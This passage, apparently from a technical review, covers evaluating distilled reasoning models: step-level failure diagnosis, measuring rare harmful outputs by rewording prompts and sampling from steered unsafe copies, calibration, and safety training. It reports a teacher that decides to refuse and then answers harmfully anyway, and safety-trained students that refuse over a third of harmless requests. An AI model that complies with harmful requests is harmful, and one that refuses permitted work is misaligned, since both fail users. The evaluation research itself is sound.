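| Dropping traces that branch often | Finished traces | Many examples of changing approach |
| Selecting traces the student could have written | Several traces per problem | The teacher's least familiar solutions |
| Interleaved-Policy Distillation | The next token after any prefix, and a shared vocabulary | Choices the student finds very unlikely, and problems the pair can't solve |
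| CARD | Finished traces | Failed attempts and how the teacher recovered from them |
| New reasoning for the teacher's answers | Answers only | All of the teacher's own reasoning |

If accuracy is the goal, these losses may be worth accepting. For a student of 3B or fewer parameters, a laboratory should compare unaltered traces, adapted traces and no training on about a thousand problems before paying for a full dataset. Larger students are more likely to benefit from unaltered traces, and dropping the traces that branch most is an easy improvement to try first. CARD's results cover students of up to 7B parameters and traces of up to 8,192 tokens, so they may not hold for the hardest problems, where recovering from a failed attempt probably matters most.

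Adapted traces are a poor choice for training a student that will stand in for its teacher in studies of the teacher's behaviour. Failed steps appeared in 29% of the R1 traces that Luo, Mao and colleagues used, and CARD aims to remove them all. If researchers used the resulting student to estimate how often R1 abandons an approach, the rewriting would determine their estimate.

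## Locating the steps where the student fails

A student that solves 30% of long geometry problems may be weak at every step, or good at all but one. The overall score doesn't distinguish these cases, but they may require different fixes. Training on examples of the weak step may be enough if there is only one, while a general weakness may require a larger student.

### Testing one step at a time

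A simple way to find a weak step is to test each one separately:

1. Write out a correct solution as a chain of steps, each with an answer that software can check.
2. For each step, give the student the problem and the correct results of all earlier steps, and let it attempt that step many times.
3. Multiply the success rates.
4. Let the student attempt the whole problem from the start, and compare its success rate with the product.

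If the student completes step $j$ with probability $s_j$ after correct earlier results, the product for $m$ steps is

$$s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_m$$

This is the expected success rate if the student follows the same route and never repairs an error. Unlike the formula with one error rate for every token, it allows some steps to be much harder than others.

*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to two problems from AIME 2024. It compared two 32B students with QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through large-scale RL. One student was trained on the LIMO dataset and the other on an updated version of s1, each with at most 1,000 traces.

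In problem 1, triangle ABC has sides of 5, 9 and 10 and is inscribed in a circle. The tangents to the circle at B and C meet at D, and the line AD crosses the circle again at P. The task is to find the length AP. The table shows how often each model solved it in eight attempts.

| Step | LIMO | s1.1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the coordinates of A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the circle's centre and radius | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
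| Find the coordinates of D | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Find AP | 25% | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| Product of the four | 19.1% | 32.8% | 87.5% |
| Whole problem | 12.5% | 37.5% | 75% |

Most of the students' failures come from the last step. If LIMO matched QwQ on that step alone, its product would rise from 19% to 67%. Perfecting the other three steps would raise it only to 25%.

The last step may also be larger than the others, since getting from D to AP involves finding P and then calculating a length. The paper's list of questions repeats the third question where the fourth should be, so it is unclear exactly what the models had to do. Splitting the step in two would show which part goes wrong.

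Problem 5 asks for the radius of the sphere that touches all four faces of a tetrahedron. The steps are to find the volume, find the surface area and combine them. LIMO, s1.1 and QwQ always succeeded at the last two steps, but LIMO never found the volume, s1.1 found it 25% of the time and QwQ always did. On the whole problem, LIMO scored 12.5%, s1.1 25% and QwQ 100%.

LIMO therefore solved the whole problem once, although it never found the volume when asked for it directly. This may be chance, because a model that fails eight times out of eight could still have a true success rate of up to 31%. LIMO may also have used a different method. The tetrahedron fits inside a 4 by 5 by 8 box and fills a third of it, so a student that uses this fact can avoid the long calculation that the question suggests.

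Eight attempts are enough to find a step as weak as these, but too few to interpret a small gap between the product and the whole-problem score. With 100 attempts at each step, a gap of 20 points would be worth investigating. If the whole-problem score is lower than the product, the student can probably do the steps but doesn't choose them, or loses track of earlier results in a long trace. If the score is higher, the student is probably repairing its errors or using a different method.

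### Which failures more traces repair

Sun and colleagues also sorted the 30 problems of AIME 2024 into four tiers by which models could solve them. The untrained 32B model solved the 4 easy problems more than half the time, and students trained on small sets did the same on the 10 medium ones. Nearly every model failed to solve the 4 extremely hard problems, and the remaining 12 were hard. The table shows average accuracy after training on different numbers of R1's traces. The results for the two largest sets come from public models trained on OpenThoughts data.

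| Training traces | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 500 | 82.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 93.4% | 28.4% | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 91.3% | 47.9% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 93.8% | 49.0% | 0% |
| 114,000 | 95.0% | 47.9% | 0% |
| 1 million | 97.5% | 64.6% | 0% |
| R1 itself | 98.8% | 78.1% | 9.4% |

On medium problems, accuracy reaches about 90% after 500 to 1,000 traces, and the subject of the traces hardly matters. Students trained on 1,000 long traces from a single branch of mathematics, such as algebra or logic puzzles, scored between 87.5% and 92.9%. They probably already had the knowledge these problems require and needed only the habit of reasoning at length. (The tiers exaggerate the pattern a little, because a problem counts as medium only if students with small training sets do well on it.)

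Sun and colleagues describe accuracy on hard problems as rising with the logarithm of the number of traces and leveling off near 65%. The evidence for a plateau there is weak. Accuracy barely changed between 5,000 and 114,000 traces, then rose by almost 17 points in a single model trained on a million traces from a different collection. Without results from a larger set, we can't tell whether it would have kept rising. The tier also has only 12 problems, so each one changes accuracy by about eight points.

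These models date from early 2025, and later students have passed that level. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, December 2025) reported a 4B student of gpt-oss-120b that scored 77.9% on AIME 2024. Unless it solved some of the extremely hard problems, it must have solved at least 78% of the hard ones, even if it solved every easy and medium one. The student started from an extensively trained model and may have seen these problems before, though it also scored 68.3% on AIME 2025. Muse Glimmer scored even higher, 94.7% on the 2026 contest, but its training also included RL. The 65% figure therefore describes one base model and the data of its time, and isn't a general limit on SFT.

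The more lasting finding is that on many problems the student can find the solution but often makes a mistake on the way. The student trained on 20,000 traces solved 80% of the 30 problems at least once in eight attempts, but its average accuracy was 63.8%. R1 solved 90% at least once and averaged 78.8%. The same pattern appears in step-by-step testing of problem 1, where s1.1 completes the last step three times in eight.

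### When the student can do every step

Some problems are hard because the solver has to choose a good approach. Sun and colleagues studied this difficulty in R1 itself, since a student trained on R1's traces is unlikely to solve problems that R1 can't.

In one of the extremely hard problems, each corner of an octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. The easy method is to group the colourings by their number of blue corners. Such a rotation exists for all 93 colourings with three or fewer blue corners and for none with five or more. It also exists for 22 of the colourings with exactly four, so the answer is (93 + 22)/256.

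R1 usually split the problem by angle of rotation instead, which leads to a very long calculation. When Sun and colleagues asked only about colourings with four blue corners, it correctly found 22, but in the full problem it counted 10. Warning it against the long calculation didn't help, but telling it to split the problem by the arrangement of blue corners did. R1 could list both approaches when asked, but misjudged which was simpler.

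In another problem, R1 had to count the points where two zigzag curves cross. In all five runs, after a hint about the shape of the curves, it calculated 384, one short of the right answer, then rejected this as impossibly large and answered 96.

A chain of sub-questions written by someone who knows the solution would miss both failures, because the questions reveal which approach to use. So the test needs an extra step in which the student sees only the problem and has to name its approach. When the teacher also chooses badly, as it does here, training on more of its traces won't teach the student to choose a good approach.

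### Marking critical tokens

Sub-questions take human effort to write, so several methods look for decisive points automatically. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) test single tokens in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*. They take one of the model's correct solutions, replace one token with the model's second choice, and let the model finish from there. They repeat this with its third choice, and mark the original token as critical if both replacements lead to a wrong answer. For example, replacing "calculate" with "determine" usually changes nothing, while replacing a 7 with an 8 may ruin the answer.

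Across five models, between 6.7% and 11.6% of tokens were critical. Ruan and colleagues then trained each model only on those tokens of its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems. Compared with ordinary SFT on the same solutions, the average score on 11 tests rose by between 0.5 points for Llama 3.1-8B and 6.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. They also tried a case closer to distillation, in which OLMo2-7B learned from Qwen's solutions. Ordinary SFT on these gave a score 4.7 points lower than training on OLMo's own solutions, and training on a selected 15% of the tokens recovered all of the loss. (Here they used a different rule to select tokens, because the two models divide text differently.)

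The method is seriously limited as a diagnostic because it marks where an error would lead to a wrong answer in solutions the model got right, not where a failed solution went wrong. Numbers make up over 80% of the critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and more than half for Llama. Many of the marks therefore show only that a wrong digit produces a wrong answer, and reveal little about the choice of solution approach. The model's confidence can't be used to identify critical tokens instead, since Qwen was about 90% confident on both critical and ordinary tokens.

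Computing time is another obstacle for long traces. Marking 1,000 solutions of about 220 tokens took half an hour on eight GPUs. The time grows roughly with the square of the length, so marking 1,000 traces of 10,000 tokens would take about 1,000 hours on the same hardware.

Binary search takes much less compute for a single failed trace. The evaluator cuts the trace in the middle and has the student continue from there 16 times. If the student often succeeds, the damaging error probably comes later in the trace, and if it almost never does, the error probably comes earlier. Seven rounds of this narrow the error's location in a 10,000-token trace to about 80 tokens and take 112 continuations. The search works only on problems the student can sometimes solve, and it works best when one error caused most of the failure.

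### Tracing sentences to the teacher or the base model

Once a wrong step has been found, it helps to know whether the student learned it from the teacher or had the habit already. Liu, Yan and colleagues investigate this by comparing three models: the teacher, the student before training and the student after training. The trained student answers new questions, and each model then computes how probable it finds every sentence of the answer. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, they use the geometric mean,

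$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right)$$

so that long sentences don't score lower just for being long. They then sort the sentences into four types:

| Type | Rule |
|---|---|
| Shared | All three models give similar probabilities, within 0.1 |
| Teacher | The teacher's probability is clearly higher than the untrained student's |
| Student | The untrained student's probability is clearly higher than the teacher's |
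| Boosted | Teacher and untrained student roughly agree, but the trained student's probability differs |

"Clearly higher" means higher by more than a set threshold. They chose this threshold, between 0.1 and 0.2, separately for each model and test to keep the types as distinct as possible.

Liu, Yan and colleagues applied this to two of R1's students, with 7B and 8B parameters, and to a larger student trained on a later version of LIMO. On both AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, more than 70% of sentences were of the teacher or boosted types. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the student analyses the question and plans. For the two smaller students, teacher sentences were also more common in correct answers, while boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones, so training had also strengthened some habits that didn't help.

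As a check, they repeated the analysis with gpt-oss-120b in place of the real teacher, R1. The share of teacher sentences fell sharply, as it should if the method detects what the student learned from R1.

They also used the method to choose training data. For each question, they kept the response with the most teacher sentences, which raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points over a random choice in four teacher-student pairs. But longer responses tend to contain more teacher sentences. In the one pair where they tested this, choosing the longest response gave 57.9%, their method 58.7%, and a random choice 56.2%, so length could account for about two thirds of the gain.

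The method's main weakness is that it compares probabilities without checking whether a sentence is true. A teacher sentence can be wrong, and teacher sentences are only correlated with correct answers. Easier questions could produce more of both. The method also requires the teacher's token probabilities. It is most useful after another test has found the failing step. If most of the wrong sentences at that step are of the student type, training hasn't replaced the student's earlier behavior. If they are of the teacher type, the student may be imitating a kind of reasoning that it can't complete.

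### Profiling repeated failures

*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, from November 2026, starts with the student's wrong answers. The student attempts each problem five times, and the pattern of its errors determines what kind of correction the teacher writes.

| Result of five attempts | Name | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more wrong, at least 80% of them with the same answer | Stubborn | Several different arguments against the mistaken idea |
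| Three or more wrong, with varied answers | Inconsistent | A complete, structured solution |
| One or two wrong | Sporadic | The smallest change that fixes the error |

Distinguishing repeated wrong answers from scattered ones is useful even without the rest of the method. A student that gives the same wrong answer every time has probably learned a wrong rule or misread the question, and taking a majority vote over its attempts won't help. Scattered answers are more likely to come from slips or from having no method.

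The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, then receives one of the wrong attempts and finds the first incorrect step. It keeps everything before that step where possible and writes several continuations. The method selects the correct continuation to whose first eight sentences the student assigns the highest probability. It ignores later sentences because almost any continuation becomes easy to predict once it is past the error.

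A student based on Llama 3.1-8B averaged 79.0% on five mathematics tests after this training, compared with 75.9% after training on the teacher's ordinary solutions to the same problems. For a 7B DeepSeek model, the scores were 80.0% and 78.1%. The teacher correctly located the first error in 88% of the 50 traces checked.

The evidence for the three-way profile is less clear. When every problem got the same request for a minimal correction, Llama's average fell to 72.9%, lower than with ordinary solutions. That suggests the uniform request was a poor choice for many problems, so the comparison probably overstates what profiling adds. Five attempts also give only a rough profile. A problem that the student gets wrong half the time has about an even chance of being classed as sporadic. The method drops any problem that the teacher can't correct, and most of the tests are much easier than AIME.

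### Recovering from a wrong turn

The first error in a trace explains a failure only if the student doesn't recover from it. Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, measured recovery in 15 open models, most of them trained on a teacher's traces. They cut a model's correct trace partway through, inserted a passage of the model's reasoning about a different question, and let the model continue. On mathematics questions that every model normally solved, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average.

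Ordinary scores didn't predict which models would recover. Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time, while the much larger LIMO student recovered only 29.3% of the time. Recovery also depended on where the interruption came. DeepSeek's distilled 32B student recovered only 21% of the time when the interruption came at the very start, but about 90% of the time when it came 60% of the way through. When Li and Goyal left the student's opening paragraph in place, its recovery rate rose from 21% to 74.5%. Models usually restate the question in that paragraph, so losing it seems to cause much of the harm.

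Students can also inherit this weakness from correct traces. Li and Goyal trained small students on correct solutions from three teachers. One teacher, AM-Thinking-32B, recovered poorly. Its students scored about as well on ordinary problems as the other teachers' students, but they recovered significantly less often.

A passage about an unrelated question is easier to recognise than a wrong sign in the student's own algebra. An evaluator can measure recovery from realistic errors by cutting failed traces just after the first wrong step and counting how often the student still reaches the right answer when it continues from there.

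### A missing step or a general lack of ability

If a student lacks only one step, giving it that step should be enough for it to solve the problem. Li and Goyal tested whether correct guidance helps models solve problems beyond their ability, defined as those the model solved at most once in eight attempts. A stronger model (R1, QwQ-32B or a large Qwen3 model) wrote a solution, and the weaker model continued from the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of it.

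On mathematics problems that were too hard for all ten models in this test, none solved more than 9.2% on average, even when given part of a solution. The best was DeepSeek's 32B student, which solved 4.1% when given a fifth of the solution and 14.2% when given four fifths. It did not clearly do better when its own teacher supplied the partial solution.

Each model did better on its own full set of unsolved problems, with success rates of 20% to 35%. But on average, 18.6% of the partial solutions already contained the right answer, and some models did not always give it even then. When DeepSeek's 1.5B student was given four fifths of the solution, the right answer was present in 46.2% of cases, but the student answered correctly in only 43.0%. Success rates were higher in programming, up to 47.3%, but with longer partial solutions most models did just as well when made to answer immediately,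 so they were probably reading the answer from them.

Unfamiliar writing doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because models given the same kind of guide on problems they could already solve were right at least 98% of the time. That check is weaker than it looks, though, since a model that can solve a problem alone can ignore the guide.

LIMO, by contrast, finished the tetrahedron problem every time it was given the volume, so it was missing one step. A student that still fails after reading most of a correct solution probably has a broader weakness. But the first four fifths of a trace may leave out the decisive idea, which may come near the end, after several failed attempts. An evaluator should therefore test the student with both partial traces and short statements of the intermediate results.

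| What happens | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Success jumps when the student receives one particular result | That step is missing |
| The student succeeds at each step but not on the whole problem | It chooses a poor approach or loses track of results |
| Short statements of results help, but partial traces don't | It has trouble following the teacher's reasoning |
| Success stays low even with most of the results | It lacks several of the skills the problem needs |

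A single problem gives too little evidence for any of these conclusions. If finding a volume is the weak step in one tetrahedron problem, the evaluator should test that step in 20 other problems with different shapes and numbers before collecting new traces. A student that fails on most of them lacks the skill, while one that fails only on the original may have made an error with that problem's awkward square roots.

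## Testing rare behaviour and safety behaviour

Some failures are too rare for an ordinary test to find. If a student gives dangerous instructions once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of catching it. A service with a million conversations a day would still produce about ten cases each day. By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 prompts that finds no failures shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

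An average rate of harmful answers also doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. Suppose one student has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to any given prompt. Another has a 1 in 10 chance on one prompt in every 1,000, and no chance on the rest. Their averages are the same, but anyone who finds one of the second student's weak prompts can get a harmful answer in about ten attempts.

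In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the same 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models up to 10,000 times each. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer (most likely tokens) | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
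| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these cases may be mistakes by the judge model that scored the answers. If a judge wrongly flags an average of one safe answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 safe answers. Someone should read a sample of the flagged answers before trusting a very low measured rate of unsafe answers.

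Small changes in wording can also affect how often a model gives a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer about once in a million attempts. They then had another model reword the question 25 times, and the worst version got a harmful answer 19% of the time.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst prompt will be in a set much larger than the one tested. They start from each prompt's elicitation probability, $p$, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They convert each probability to a score,

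$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with $\log n$ on the other axis. The line implies that

$$-\log Q(n) = K\,n^{-c}$$

for some constants $K$ and $c$, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log Q$ by the same factor.

For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 prompts is 1 in 1,000, the tenth highest is 1 in 10,000, and the rest of the top ten lie on the line between them. Then $-\log p$ is 6.91 for the highest and 9.21 for the tenth highest, so the factor is 6.91/9.21 = 0.75.

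| Number of prompts | $-\log Q$ | Forecast for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Among 100,000 prompts, the worst one would then produce the behaviour about once in 50 attempts, although no tested prompt produced it more than once in 1,000 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low.

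The forecast assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, but attackers have a strong incentive to use different ones. It also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, but a line fitted to ten points can change a lot from one test set to another.

A reasoning student can reach the same answer through many different traces, so an evaluator has to sample many traces per prompt to measure how likely that answer is. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. They also tried repeated sampling on a smaller scale, with 100 to 500 answers per prompt. In about three quarters of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer would exceed 50%.

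### Sampling from a less safe copy

For a single prompt, Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling. They make a copy of the model that misbehaves more often, sample answers from the copy, and correct for the difference. Let $p$ be the original model, $q$ the copy, and $h(y)$ equal to 1 if answer $y$ shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. With $k$ answers sampled from $q$, the estimated rate is

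$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

If the copy gives an answer 2,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as 1/2,000 in the estimate. The estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

Suppose a student misbehaves in one answer in 10,000 and its copy does so in one in five. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 100 show the behaviour. If each of these has a weight of 1/2,000, the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the student's rate of 0.0001. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Sampling directly from the student would take about 1.25 million answers to reach the same precision.

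In practice the weights vary, so the gain is smaller. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They made the unsafe copy by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it generates text. The vector is the difference between the model's average internal states on unsafe and safe examples.

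Long traces make the weights much less stable, because each weight is the product of the ratios for all the tokens. If the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1 at each token, independently, then the total over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 10, and typical weights differ by factors of more than 20,000. A few answers would then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues limit this by letting the copy write only the opening tokens and the original model write the rest, so the ratio is exactly 1 for every token after the switch. They explain how to extend the method to reasoning models but tested it only on models that answer directly.

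Importance sampling also requires the model's weights, so a laboratory can use it on its own student and on an open teacher, but not on a closed teacher.

### Raising the threshold in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires only a model's answers. It is based on an engineering technique called subset simulation and suits behaviour that varies by degree, such as response length.

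They applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, to estimate how often a random prompt leads to a response of at least 20,000 tokens:

1. They sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens.
2. They made small random changes to the prompts behind those responses, kept only changes that still gave at least 878 tokens, and so built a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth now had at least 1,719 tokens.
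3. They repeated this from 1,719 tokens, and the threshold rose to 8,118.
4. In the set built from that threshold, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens.

Each of the three completed stages kept one tenth of the probability, so the estimate is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 0.000335$$

or about 1 in 3,000. The whole procedure took 3,700 responses, since each later stage reused 100 prompts. The same number of independent random prompts would have produced one such response on average, which is too few to estimate a rate.

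The result depends heavily on how the random prompts are built. Eshra and colleagues build 40-token strings from random numbers, using another model's vocabulary, and changing that model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. They therefore present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as rates users would see. They checked the method against direct sampling only for more common events.

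DeepSeek's distilled 8B Llama model did badly on this test, exceeding 20,000 tokens on 16% of the prompts built from a small Qwen model's vocabulary, compared with 0.4% for Qwen3-14B. Runaway reasoning was common enough in this student to measure with 200 prompts.

| Method | What it estimates | Access needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | The worst prompt in a much larger set | Many answers per prompt, or token probabilities | Future prompts differ from the tested ones |
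| Importance sampling | The rate for a given prompt | Model weights | Unstable weights on long traces |
| Subset simulation | The rate over a defined set of prompts | Answers only | The prompts don't resemble real use |

To judge a student against an open teacher, an evaluator can run the same method with the same prompts and judge on both.

### Inherited uncertainty

A student can match its teacher's answers without estimating their reliability as the teacher does. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their confidence with each answer. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The table compares DeepSeek's 32B student with R1 and with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares the student's base model but was not trained on R1's traces.

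| Test | Measure | Qwen Instruct | Student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Accuracy | 9.7% | 65.7% | 68.0% |
| | Calibration error | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.136 |
| GPQA Diamond | Accuracy | 39.4% | 62.6% | 68.7% |
| | Calibration error | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | Accuracy | 5.3% | 7.3% | 29.7% |
| | Calibration error | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.324 |

The student's accuracy on AIME is within three points of R1's, but its calibration error is almost twice R1's on AIME and more than 2.5 times R1's on GPQA Diamond.

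The student's calibration improved over the Instruct model's partly because its accuracy rose. A model that always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.80 when it is right 10% of the time and 0.24 when it is right 66% of the time, even though its confidence never distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A better measure is how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. On AIME this was 70% for the Instruct model, 81% for the student and 94% for R1, so the student's confidence became a better guide to which answers were wrong, but remained well short of its teacher's.

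The wording of the reasoning is an unreliable guide to a student's confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared this with estimates of the model's internal confidence. An 8B student of an updated R1 sounded more decisive than the full R1 and had higher estimated internal confidence, although it was less accurate. On Humanity's Last Exam, the student answered 6% of questions correctly but scored 0.68 for decisiveness.

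Gani and colleagues found the opposite change in wording when they compared two ordinary models with versions trained on R1's traces for mathematics and science. On one science test, the Llama model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence, estimated from token probabilities, rose from 0.74 to 0.79. The model had picked up R1's hesitant phrases without becoming less certain. But their three estimates of internal confidence often differed for the same trace, so the exact size of the mismatch is uncertain.

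The way a laboratory collects traces can also change how much a student hedges. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) compared students trained with and without traces in which the teacher's reasoning referred to the correct diagnosis it had been given. The student trained with those traces corrected itself 0.83 times per response and expressed uncertainty 4.53 times. The student trained without them corrected itself 0.15 times and expressed uncertainty 2.12 times. The teacher's figures were 0.28 and 4.09, so neither student hedged as the teacher did.

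Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, argue that part of the problem is training on one response per prompt, because the student learns from only one of the answers the teacher might have given and so underestimates how much those answers vary. They trained small student models on GPT-2's answers to biomedical questions and measured how closely the variation in the students' answers matched the teacher's. The score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.071 with one response per prompt, 0.109 with three and 0.138 with five. It rose to 0.152 when they weighted the responses by how variable each model was.

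The evidence that students' answers vary less than the teacher's is mixed. In another of their experiments, the students' answers varied about as much as the teacher's, or slightly more. Enough random samples reproduce the teacher's frequencies anyway, so more responses per prompt should help most when the dataset is small or its prompts have little in common. However, GPT-2's short answers are very different from modern reasoning traces.

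Training on only the teacher's top choice removes this information more directly. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), students trained this way were overconfident when the teacher was small. Students trained on the teacher's full distribution matched its confidence on the predictions they were confident about, but with larger teachers they became underconfident on the rest.

A student that reports its confidence should be trained to match its own ability, not the teacher's. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) has the student attempt a problem repeatedly, then replaces the confidence statement in its training text with its success rate. If the teacher is right 90% of the time on some type of problem and the student 60%, the student should learn to report 60%.

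An agent's chance of completing a whole run also depends on how its errors cluster, so it can't be judged from confidence in each step alone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures calibration over whole runs, and notes that researchers have hardly tested how well calibration transfers to smaller student agents.

### Refusals and harmful answers after training on traces

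Training on traces can almost eliminate a model's tendency to decline questions. Zeng and colleagues counted how often each model declined a question on two tests of factual knowledge.

| Model size | Instruct model | Student of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,136 | 102 |
| 32B | 2,492 | 76 |

R1 declined to answer 81 times, so the 32B student copied its teacher's behaviour almost exactly. But R1 was right on 29.7% of SimpleQA questions and the student on only 7.3%, so the student made many more false statements by answering about as often. A correctness filter makes such statements more likely because it discards traces in which the teacher declines for lack of knowledge. The Instruct models had also received separate training as assistants, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traces.

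For harmful requests, the relevant comparison is between a model before and after training on traces. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) makes this comparison using a safety score for harmful requests and a utility score for legitimate ones. Both scores are necessary because a model that refuses everything has a perfect safety score.

Adding the teacher's safe responses to the training set doesn't reliably fix a student that complies too easily. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that attacks still often succeeded after this training, and examined the reasoning before the responses for a cause. In some traces, the teacher failed to identify the request as harmful. In others, it went back and forth over whether to help, included dangerous details, or concluded that it should refuse and then answered anyway. A student trained on these traces learns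 the risky reasoning along with the refusal.

Filtering the traces with a safety classifier made most of these patterns much rarer, but the share with mild wavering rose from 33% to 66%. If that share is measured among the remaining traces, it could have risen because the filter removed the others. A filter that checks only the final response would miss all of these patterns except the last.

Dedicated safety training can also make a student refuse too much. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful requests into fragments, so the model had to combine them to infer the request. It tested DeepSeek's 7B student after two kinds of safety training. SafePATH trains a model to begin its reasoning with a short safety reminder, and STAR-1 trains it on examples of reasoning about safety rules.

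| Model | Unsafe responses to split requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | not given here | 1.6% |
| After SafePATH | 18% | 41.2% |
| After STAR-1 | 45% | 36.4% |

Both versions refused more than a third of the harmless requests in a test of overcaution, but often failed to refuse when the harm was spread across the prompt. They seem to have learned to react more to alarming words than to the purpose of a request.

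### Deliberative alignment

Deliberative alignment is meant to teach a model to reason about the safety rules themselves. OpenAI used it to train its o-series reasoning models to recall the relevant parts of written safety policies and apply them before answering (*Deliberative alignment*, 2024).

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, reproduced the method with open models:

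1. They gave a teacher a prompt together with the safety rules for that kind of request, and asked for reasoning and a response.
2. They removed the rules from the prompt but kept the reasoning that used them.
3. A safety classifier discarded unsafe examples.
4. The student trained on the rest by SFT, and in some experiments then by RL with the classifier as the source of reward.

The training prompts leave out the rules, so the student has to learn them from the reasoning. In OpenAI's version, the teacher and student can be the same model. Pathmanathan and Huang instead trained six smaller models using seven teachers, most of them distilled from R1.

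The SFT stage taught the students to reason about safety but left some of their old behaviour in place. When a student answered a prompt unsafely, it often answered the same prompt safely in more than half of eight attempts. Its unsafe answers were also closer to what it would have written before training, as measured by the KL divergence between the two versions' token probabilities. Larger or safer teachers didn't always produce safer students, but very weak teachers did clear damage. With a 1.5B teacher, a 14B student lost about half its score on general tests.

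Pathmanathan and Huang used this finding to choose among the eight answers. They compared the student's internal states before and after training, and picked the answer for which they differed most. Averaged over all the pairs, this cut the success rate of attacks on three safety benchmarks by 28%, 31% and 35% compared with a single answer. It also lowered scores by 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. Choosing the answer in which the student was most confident raised the success rate of attacks by 46% to 87%, although similar rules work well in mathematics.

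RL didn't remove the old behaviour either. After the RL stage, using the same selection method to choose among eight answers cut the success rate of attacks by 22%, 35% and 48%, so students trained in both stages still produced many unsafe answers that a better choice could avoid. These reductions don't measure how many unsafe answers remained in total.

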